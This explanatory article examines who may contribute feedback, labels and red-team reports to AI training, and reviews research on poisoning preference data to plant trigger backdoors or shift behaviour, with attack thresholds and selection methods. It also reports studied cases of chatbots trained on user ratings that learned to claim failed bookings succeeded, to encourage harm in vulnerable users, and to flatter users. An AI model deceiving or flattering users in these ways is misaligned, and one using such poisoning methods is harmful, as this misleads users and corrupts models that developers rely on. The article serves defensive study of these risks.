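# Gating who may contribute feedback, labels and red-team reports to AI systems

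## How outside contributions reach an AI system and what gating means

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get part of their training and test data from people outside the company. Paid workers compare answers and mark the better one. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Visitors to public websites vote on which of two models did better, and people skilled at breaking software send in prompts that made a model misbehave. Each of these is a *contribution*, meaning something an outsider sends that a developer or evaluator uses to train or evaluate a model.

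A *gate* is a rule or check that decides whose contributions count. Some gates require only an email address, while others require a passport scan, an exam and a contract. How much a gate can protect depends on what happens to a contribution after it passes, which differs a good deal between labels, ratings, votes and reports.

### A paid annotator's label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people paid to label, rank or write material for a model. For each prompt, an annotator ranked four to nine model-written answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields one preference label, a record that someone judged one answer better than another.

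The team then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict these labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. In the last stage, the main model wrote answers to some 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An annotator's label therefore affects the main model indirectly, through a reward model that scores many answers no person has read.

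The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters: adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training means searching for the scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible.

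Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, and A really is the better answer. The formula then gives a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer A and a 27% chance for B. An honest label for A was already likely, so the training step widens the gap only slightly, in proportion to 27%. A false label for B narrows the gap in proportion to 73%, a step nearly three times as large. Further honest labels on the same pair can widen the gap again. If 100 annotators had judged the pair and 73 had chosen A, switching one of those 73 labels to B would lower the best-fitting difference in scores only from 0.99 to 0.94.

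A pair may have only one judge. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that in the public preference dataset from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a single annotator chose each prompt and ranked the two answers to it. Because nobody else labels the same pair, only the labels on similar pairs can counteract a false label. The false label also affects the scores of similar answers, because a reward model computes every score from one set of internal parameters, and a training step that raises B's score tends to raise the scores of answers that resemble B.

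Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, scores an answer using the main model itself. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability under a fixed reference copy of the model, multiplied by a constant. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula, and each label directly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The more strongly the model's current scores contradict the label, the larger the adjustment. This is sensible when labels are honest, because the model has most to learn from the pairs it ranks wrongly, but it also means that a false label has the most effect where the model was right. DPO remains in wide use, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes it as the foundation of modern preference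 training.

### A user's thumbs-up

A user who rates a reply usually sends more than the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the entire conversation around a rated reply may be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Anthropic also unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy, but it probably also limits gating, because staff who later work with the rating cannot look up what else the account has sent. Any check on the account would have to happen before the link is cut.

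*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the path at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply and pick a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million replies, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the set, and trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. They then trained a Llama model using this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, and tested it on live users. The helpfulness and safety models were based on annotators' labels. The researchers knew that some user feedback was adversarial. They tried filtering out feedback that worked against safety, but this brought only marginal gains, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on the safety reward model to offset them.

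Ratings can also reach a model in other ways. For the chat models in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), developers trained a model to predict thumbs-ups and used its predictions to help select answers for further training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods that need no separate reward model: KTO, which learns from single up or down ratings, and DPO, which needs a preferred and a rejected answer.

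### A vote on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website, open to everyone, where a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models chosen by the platform. The visitor then votes using one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and the operators filter out conversations containing a model's or company's name. These precautions protect the vote from visitors' loyalties to particular models or companies without restricting who may visit.

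The operators fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, scoring each model rather than each answer, and rank the models by score. In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over three million. A single false vote among thousands hardly changes a score, but a small change can reverse the order of two models of nearly equal strength. Votes matter even if they aren't used for training, because leading developers and companies cite the ranking widely.

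### A red-team report

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and a red-team report describes a flaw found that way. The simplest report is a prompt and the harmful answer it produced. A developer can have an annotator mark a refusal as better than the harmful answer, then train a reward model on the pair as it would on any other. Meta, for example, trained its safety reward model on adversarial prompts and harmful completions, with labels from expert annotators. In the training process that Rando and Tramèr study, the same person writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer and then labels which answer is less harmful.

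A report can also affect whether a model is released. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's reviews before a ChatGPT update, which include automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and a trial on a small number of users. For frontier models and risky new features, the company adds red-teaming by its own people and by outsiders. The results can conflict, so someone still has to weigh them. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update because trial users liked it, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, which had made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger.

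A dishonest tester can report an invented flaw, which can waste engineers' time or delay a release. A tester can also find a real flaw and not report it, which leaves the developer more confident in the model than the testing justified, with no false document for anyone to discover.

### What a gate can check

Developers can use gates to check five different things, and a pass on one is easy to mistake for a pass on another.

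| What the gate checks | Example of a check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who someone is | An identity document | People can lie under their own names |
| Whether they are one distinct person | A personhood credential: a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, designed not to reveal who they are | One person can still send false contributions |
| Whether they are skilled | A screening test | Someone able to spot the better answer can mark the worse one |
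| How they have behaved before | Results on gold questions: tasks with known answers, mixed into the work | Good conduct can stop at any time |
| Whether this contribution is sound | A second annotator's opinion, or a rerun of the prompt in a red-team report | The comparison may itself be unreliable |

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT mainly tested skill. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which answers were better and which text was sensitive, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. For Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues sketch a check of behaviour that compares a visitor's votes with earlier visitors' votes on the same pairs of models. Some limits work only alongside another check. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each user ID, which limits a person only if they have a single ID.

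A person can prove their identity, prove that they are one distinct person, demonstrate skill and have a clean record, yet still deliberately mark the worse answer as better. Checking the contribution itself is a more direct test of honesty, but this is hard for preferences. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences are subjective and have no gold standard, so even a human reviewer cannot reliably tell a malicious label from an unusual taste. OpenAI's screened annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reviewer who discarded every label that a colleague disputed would lose more than a quarter of the data, most of it presumably honest. Red-team reports are easier to check because an engineer can run the prompt again and look at the answer.

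### Who may try to get through

The most common problem may be careless workers, who want the pay without the effort and click more or less at random. This shrinks the majority's lead, whereas coordinated sabotage can reverse it. Suppose that, of 1,000 annotators, 550 would honestly choose answer A and 450 answer B. If a representative 100 of them click at random, A still leads by about 545 to 455. If the same 100 all choose B on purpose, B leads by 505 to 495.

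An impostor contributes under an identity or qualification that is not theirs. The account may be bought, borrowed or used without its owner's knowledge. Wu and colleagues, for example, mention malware on a user's device that submits comparisons in the user's name. Some impostors do competent, honest work and lie only about who is doing it.

In a Sybil attack, one person acts through many accounts that appear to belong to different people. The natural defense is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. This does not stop a colluding group, whose members are separate people who have agreed on what to send. An attacker can also assemble such a group by paying annotators who already have permission to contribute.

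A qualified person with a hostile aim is harder to screen out. This person uses their real name, has a single account and real expertise, and joins in order to send false contributions. Rando and Tramèr assume an attacker who already works as an annotator, and Wu and colleagues describe how an attacker could become one, through an online labour marketplace or an outsourcing firm. The last threat is an insider at the company that runs the gate. An employee with the right access can approve an applicant, alter a record or pass on the gold questions, and checks on applicants do not cover that employee.

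### The argument for gating

The case for restricting who may contribute rests on four premises:

1. A small number of false contributions can do harm.
2. Checks at admission keep out most of the people who would send them.
3. Those who are admitted send honest contributions.
4. Turning people away costs less than the harm avoided.

The following sections test each premise against experiments and documented cases. The premises do not all support one another. If a handful of false labels can change a model, the case for a gate is strong, but a gate that stops most attackers is not enough, because the few who get through can still do the damage. If it takes thousands of false labels, an imperfect gate may be enough, but there may also be so many honest contributors that no gate is needed. The second and third premises are also separate claims, because a gate may keep out nearly every impostor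 and Sybil attacker and still admit a qualified person who lies.

The drawbacks in the fourth premise include expense, delay and the loss of honest people who fail a check or decline to take it. Their absence changes what the developer learns. Han and colleagues turned to users' reactions because expert annotators often want different things from a chatbot than its users do, and Chiang and colleagues attribute the variety of their prompts to their open site.

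## How many false preference labels it takes to change a model

The first premise in the argument for gating is that a small number of false contributions can do harm. Researchers have tested this for preference labels by data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting part of a dataset, training a model on it and comparing the result with a model trained on clean data. The share of labels they had to corrupt to change the model ranges from 0.5% to 25% or more across experiments. Much of that variation depends on whether the attacker can change the text as well as the label, whether they can choose which comparisons to corrupt, and whether the researchers measure the reward model or the finished chatbot.

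### A reward model is easier to corrupt than a chatbot

Rando and Tramèr simulated an attacker who writes the prompts as well as labelling the answers. The attacker ends each prompt with a secret word, called the trigger, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The aim is to create a backdoor, so that the finished chatbot gives harmful answers to anyone who includes the trigger in a prompt and behaves normally otherwise. The researchers tested this on about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, using Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

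Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to mislead the reward model. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% poisoning, that share fell to 42.5%, below chance, when the prompt contained the trigger. With 5% poisoning, it fell to 28%. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74%, so a developer running ordinary tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

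The chatbot trained with this reward model was much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr collected its answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them for harmfulness with a clean reward model. In both sizes of model, the backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. An attacker interested in a single topic needed to poison only 3% to produce a backdoor, which worked mainly on requests about murder.

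One likely reason for the gap is that the attacker never writes the chatbot's answers. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels because it already has to tolerate honest disagreement among annotators. Their setup favoured the attacker, since both stages of training used the same prompts and nobody checked the labels. Even so, they thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

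### Changing the label alone

Many annotators only choose between prewritten answers to prewritten prompts. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested what such an annotator could do. The attacker wants the chatbot to write longer answers, which cost more because AI companies commonly charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a dataset of 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness, and reversed 5% of the labels.

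They did this in two ways. In one, they picked at random from the pairs where the annotator had preferred the shorter answer. In the other, they picked pairs whose answers differed greatly in length but little in safety.

| Measure | No poisoning | 5% picked at random | 5% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
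| Average length of the chatbot's answers, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Chatbot's answers rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Here the reward model changed only slightly, yet the chatbot's answers became 36% longer, the reverse of what Rando and Tramèr found. The results probably differ because the attackers wanted different behaviour. A chatbot can easily write longer answers, so reinforcement learning has plenty of them to reward and can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. But a chatbot trained to be safe rarely produces harmful answers for the reward model to reward.

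Some attackers can write the answers as well as label them. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds complete preference pairs to the reward model's training data so that the chatbot will mention a chosen person or product favourably or unfavourably. An annotator who only clicks on answers cannot do this, but a company that sells finished preference datasets could.

### Poisoning a model trained by DPO

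DPO has no reward model to corrupt first. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of DPO against false preference labels, covering 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Fu and colleagues tested two attacks. In the first, the attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and rewrites the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. With 3% of Anthropic's dataset poisoned this way, the trigger made models mention the subject more often. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points in one model to 82 in another. In the second attack, the attacker adds a trigger and swaps the labels but leaves the answers unchanged. With 5% of a second dataset poisoned, the trigger lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, but their honesty scores by at most 12.

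Larger models were not reliably safer. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, mentions rose by an average of 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model. In the Yi 1.5 family, the larger of two models was slightly more resistant.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the effect was roughly log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the effect rises in a straight line with the share. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and mentions of Tesla, the fitted line is

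ln f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned fraction of the data. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. With no poison, the formula gives mentions in 0.06% of answers, rising to 0.25% at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even minimal poisoning can substantially alter a model. For this trigger, though, their own formula suggests that poisoning below 1% did very little and that most of the damage came between 3% and 5%.

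The effect also depends heavily on the trigger. In the main experiments, the trigger was an ordinary question, and 3% poisoned data increased Llama 3's mentions of Tesla by 6 points. When the researchers instead used a word that looked out of place in the prompt, the same share of poisoned data increased mentions by 97 points. A threshold measured with one trigger may therefore not hold for another.

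*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest threshold for a finished model. The researchers used the same 42,500 harmlessness comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, and their attacker also adds a trigger and reverses the label. With DPO, poisoning comparisons at random required about 4–5% of the data, about the same as with RLHF. The researchers then trained a model on clean data, used it to find the comparisons with the most influence on training, and poisoned those instead. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model with 0.5% of the data poisoned this way averaged 3.42, almost the same as a model with 4% poisoned at random. After only two passes, poisoning 0.5% had little effect.

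Without a trigger, the attack was far weaker. Reversing a chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random, and both had less effect than a random attack with a trigger. This seems to conflict with *RLHFPoison*, where poisoning 5% of the labels without a trigger made answers noticeably longer. The results probably differ because annotators who judge harmlessness pay little attention to length, so few honest labels contradict an attacker who favours long answers. An attacker who wants a generally harmful chatbot, however, has to outweigh almost every honest label.

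The evidence is mixed on whether DPO is more fragile than training with a reward model. Rando and Tramèr also tried selecting the comparisons with the greatest difference in harmfulness, which worked about as well as selecting them at random. Selection probably helps more under DPO, because false labels there have the most effect where the model was right. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that favours DPO. In its mathematical analysis, the further the attacker wants to move a model from its starting point, the more DPO tends to hold it back compared with RLHF.

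A model trained by DPO can also learn a false preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training two models by DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, meant to make them speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. Poisoning raised the attack's success rate, but the preference carried over only partly to the models' responses to new prompts.

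### Why chosen labels do more damage than random ones

The direction in which a false label moves a model depends on how the two answers differ. If the wrongly preferred answer is longer and ruder, the label favours both length and rudeness. A hundred false labels picked at random favour a hundred different mixtures of qualities, so much of their effect cancels out. If each label moves the model by one unit, a hundred labels move it 100 units when they all point in the same direction, but only 10, the square root of 100, when they are all at right angles to one another, which is possible because a model has thousands of dimensions. An attacker who chooses the labels can pick ones that move the model in the same direction and avoid side effects that a developer might notice.

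Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified form of DPO. In their model, reversing a given label always adds the same fixed vector to the gradient, the quantity that tells the training algorithm which way to adjust the parameters. To reach a particular target, the attacker must find a set of labels whose vectors add up to the required total. No single vector can be longer than 2β, where β is the constant that multiplies the scores in DPO. The number of reversed labels must therefore be at least

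‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient that the clean data would produce at the attacker's target. A target that strongly contradicts the data has a long gradient and needs many false labels. The researchers also give conditions under which no set of a given size can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

Yang and colleagues used 7 false labels among 50 comparisons in one case and 10 among 401 in another. These figures are not thresholds for changing a model, because Yang and colleagues first picked the labels to reverse and then defined the target as the model those reversals would produce. A small attack was therefore certain to exist. The experiments show that an algorithm can find such an attack, but not whether seven labels could achieve something an attacker would want.

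In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an attack that already works and ask how many of its false labels are unnecessary. A reward model represents each answer with a fixed number of features, such as 4,096 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When a dataset contains many more comparisons than features, different sets of labels can produce exactly the same reward model, so an attacker can look for the set with the fewest false labels.

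The method reduced the number of labels reversed in the 5% attack from *RLHFPoison* by 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20–30% on one of about 161,000. An attacker would still have to reverse at least 3.5% of the labels. On the larger dataset the attack was also weaker, and one model's answers lengthened by only half as much as under the original attack. The theory assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and knows how the reward model represents answers. If even this attacker avoids less than a third of the reversals, the 5% figure does not seem to come from an inefficient attack.

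### Whether the share or the number matters

If an attack needs a fixed share of the labels, a developer can make it harder by collecting more labels, since a dataset ten times as large would take ten times as many false labels to corrupt. If it needs a fixed number, extra honest labels give no protection, and a larger dataset may be riskier because it takes more annotators to produce.

Most of the theory on preference labels suggests that the share of false labels matters more than their absolute number. Nika and colleagues studied attackers who add new pairs to an existing dataset, and Yang and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the dataset. The lower bound from Yang and colleagues implies much the same for reversed labels. The gradient g is a sum over all the comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly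 doubles the length of g. Each reversed label still contributes at most 2β, so the minimum number of reversed labels roughly doubles too.

Rando and Tramèr also concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, but their evidence is limited. Training the chatbot for two passes on data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass on data with 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. However, the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, and the dataset size never changed.

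The best-known evidence for a fixed number is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Its main experiments concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and it did not test preference labels. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but about 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

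Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In both kinds of training, the attacker supplies the text the model learns to reproduce, whereas a preference annotator usually only picks between texts a model has written. The researchers also stress that they did not show a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training a real chatbot goes through.

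The two sets of results may be compatible. Honest labels on similar pairs counteract a false label that has no trigger, so adding honest data weakens its effect. A trigger appears only in the poisoned items, so honest data contain no examples of what should follow it. The number of false labels may therefore matter more for backdoors, and their share of the dataset more for general changes in behaviour. A direct test would keep the number of triggered preference labels fixed while adding honest ones. Rando and Tramèr, Fu and colleagues, and Pathmanathan and colleagues varied the amount of poison within datasets of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together and their effects cannot be separated. Until someone runs that test, developers have no good reason to assume that a larger dataset protects against backdoors.

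### An example with 200 annotators

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons from 200 annotators, who each judge 500. One dishonest annotator controls 0.5% of the labels, and ten control 5%. The table converts the experimental results into numbers of annotators, assuming that the effect on the model depends on the share of labels that are false, not the total number.

| Experiment | What the attacker changes | Share | Annotators out of 200 |
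|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr: reward model prefers harmful answers after a trigger | Prompt and label, picked at random | 0.5% | 1 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: DPO model gives harmful answers after a trigger | Prompt and label, chosen from the whole dataset | 0.5% | 1 |
| Rando and Tramèr: RLHF chatbot gives harmful answers after a trigger | Prompt and label, picked at random | 5% | 10 |
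| Wang and colleagues: RLHF chatbot writes longer answers | Label only, chosen from the whole dataset | 5% | 10 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: DPO model becomes more harmful without a trigger | Label only, chosen from the whole dataset | 25% | 50 |

The rows with chosen comparisons overstate the danger from a single annotator, who can falsify only the comparisons they receive. If the developer assigns work at random, each of the 200 annotators sees two or three of the 500 most influential comparisons. An annotator who falsifies their entire workload is therefore closer to the random attacks, which needed 4–5% of the data to change a finished model. The figures for chosen comparisons better describe a person with access to the whole dataset, such as an employee or a data supplier. An annotator who writes their own prompts falls in between, because they can choose what their comparisons are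 about.

The number of annotators an attack needs determines how good a gate has to be. Suppose 20 dishonest people apply to become annotators and the gate has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. On average, two get in. The chance that at least one gets in is 88%, so the gate is a poor defence against an attack that needs only one annotator. It is an excellent defence if the attack needs ten, because the chance that ten or more get in is below 1 in 100,000.

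That second figure assumes that each applicant's chance of getting past the check is independent of the others'. Twenty applicants working for the same organization might all use the same method. If it works once, it may work for all of them, and the developer could end up with 20 dishonest annotators supplying 10% of the labels.

If an attack depends on the number of false labels rather than their share, the danger grows with the project. If the developer expands to a million comparisons from 2,000 annotators, an attack that needs 5% of the labels will take 100 dishonest annotators. One that needs 5,000 labels will still take only ten, and the developer will have to screen ten times as many people to keep them out.

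### Whether the results apply to commercial models

In all of these preference-label experiments, the researchers poisoned the data and trained the models themselves. They used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and datasets of no more than a few hundred thousand comparisons. To save computing power, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. Commercial developers train larger models in more stages, and they may combine labels from several sources, which would make an annotator's 0.5% of one dataset a smaller share of the total. The results by model size give no clear basis for predicting whether a larger model would be more or less resistant.

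The experiments also leave out possible defences. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels, but a developer could compare annotators with one another or combine labels in ways that limit each person's influence. Choosing the most damaging comparisons would also be harder if the company kept its model private. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared only 22% of theirs with each other. An attacker who practised on an open model would probably pick many of the wrong comparisons for a private one.

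None of these experiments is evidence that anyone has damaged a commercial chatbot through false preference labels. But a lack of public reports would not rule this out, because most of the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. A developer who did not know the trigger could run a full set of ordinary safety tests on such a model and find nothing wrong.

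## What ordinary users can do through ratings of answers

A paid annotator has to be hired before submitting a false label, but a user usually needs only an account to rate a chatbot's answers. Hilel and colleagues list three reasons these ratings seemed safe, and the experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* cast doubt on all of them. The first is that one person's ratings should count for little in a large crowd. The second is that researchers have often described preference training as changing a model's tone rather than its knowledge. The third is that users can only react to what the chatbot writes, not decide it.

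### An attacker who can only ask and rate

The attacker in these experiments can only write prompts and rate the replies. The prompts lead the chatbot to make a false statement in some replies and an ordinary one in others. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up to the false replies or a thumbs-down to the ordinary ones. The chatbot writes every reply, so each record has the same form as honest feedback, with a prompt, a reply and a rating.

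The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, which does not need a second answer for comparison. Each rating produces a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−f β (r − z)))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The log ratio r, which DPO also uses, compares the model with a fixed reference copy. The reference point z measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have drifted from the copy overall, and β is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.1. A thumbs-up makes a reply more probable and a thumbs-down makes it less probable. Under this formula, repeated ratings add up. If training has already made a reply ten times as probable as it was at the start, and z is still close to zero, the next thumbs-up pushes r upwards about 99% as hard as the first one did.

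Hilel and colleagues used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and simulated all the ratings. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset. After training, they counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to a normal one.

| Attempted change | Attacker's ratings | Ordinary ratings | Attacker's answer preferred, before | After |
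|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51–65% |
| The same, if the attacker could also write the replies | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 97% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The range in the first row reflects two ways of wording the prompts. The false news was four made-up headlines about Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. Just 250 false ratings had a large effect. The insecure code exchanged data with websites without first checking that they were genuine, which could let someone intercept the data.

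Preventing the attacker from writing the replies weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer relying on such a test would not have noticed anything wrong. Hilel and colleagues conclude that a few hundred ratings are enough for the attack to work. Their figures support this for the invented animal and the news, but less clearly for the code, where the attacker supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings.

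### How far the changes spread

The test questions did not include the attacker's prompts, and everyone who uses a chatbot normally gets the same model, so a change that shows up in these tests could affect any user who asks about the subject. But it is easier to make a model prefer a false statement when it is one of two options than to make it produce that statement on its own. In a revised version of the paper, Hilel and colleagues also asked open questions and used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and the results were weaker on this harder test.

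Zephyr is also small by current standards, and even without false ratings it preferred the made-up headlines about a third of the time. False ratings might have less effect on a model that is more accurate about the Federal Reserve.

The news experiment kept the number of false ratings fixed while adding honest ones, which is close to the test that is missing for paid labels. With 1,000 false ratings, raising the number of honest ratings from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the attacker's share of ratings from 33% to 9%, but the model's preference for the false headlines fell only from 85% to 73%. This suggests that the number of false ratings matters more than their share.

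However, the ordinary ratings had little chance of counteracting the attack, because they concerned unrelated subjects and Zephyr had already trained on the dataset they came from. On a real service, many people would ask about the Federal Reserve, and some would give a false answer a thumbs-down. Hardly anyone would ask about an invented animal. An attacker would probably find it easier to plant a claim about an obscure person or product than about a subject in the daily news.

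At commercial scale, it makes a large difference whether an attacker needs a fixed number of false ratings or a fixed share of the dataset. Meta's dataset of user reactions had a million replies, about 100,000 of them with hearts. If a fixed number is enough, 250 false hearts might plant a claim, and a person rating 25 replies a day could send them in ten days. If an attacker needs 9% of the dataset, they need 90,000 replies, almost as many as all those with hearts.

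### Sincere users can also train bad behaviour

Ratings can do damage even if nobody means any harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the users, other language models produced the users' ratings, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

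In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The original model was safe in almost all of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

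The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users sensible. Only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible, because it could tell the two groups apart by other differences.

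Ratings from the other 98%, the sensible users, give vulnerable users almost no protection if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, because the ratings come from different conversations. If 1,000 users rated a chatbot that treated them all alike, encouragement would please 20 and displease 980, so training would discourage it. But a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can please all 1,000 by encouraging the 20 and advising the rest properly. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor triggered by signs of vulnerability in the conversation.

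Paid annotation is less exposed to this problem. The model usually knows nothing about the annotator judging its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and some chatbots also remember earlier chats.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Real users who are vulnerable in this way probably rate few replies, and less consistently than simulated ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. They ran no trials with real users, partly because doing so might have been unethical. The results were not limited to one model, as harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

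### Why checking the user does not solve this

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop taking prescribed medication, and two people give that reply a thumbs-up. One wants to damage the chatbot, while the other is unwell and feels that somebody finally understands. The company receives the same prompt, reply and rating from both. A passport or a personhood credential would show that both are real people, but not which of them meant harm.

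A test of honesty would not reliably separate them either, because the second person is telling the truth about liking the reply. So the third premise in the argument for gating, that those admitted send honest contributions, could be true of every user, and the ratings could still teach the model to do harm.

A developer could try to exclude people who seem vulnerable, but this would require intrusive judgments about their mental state. It would also discard their complaints, which may be the best warning that the chatbot is treating them badly.

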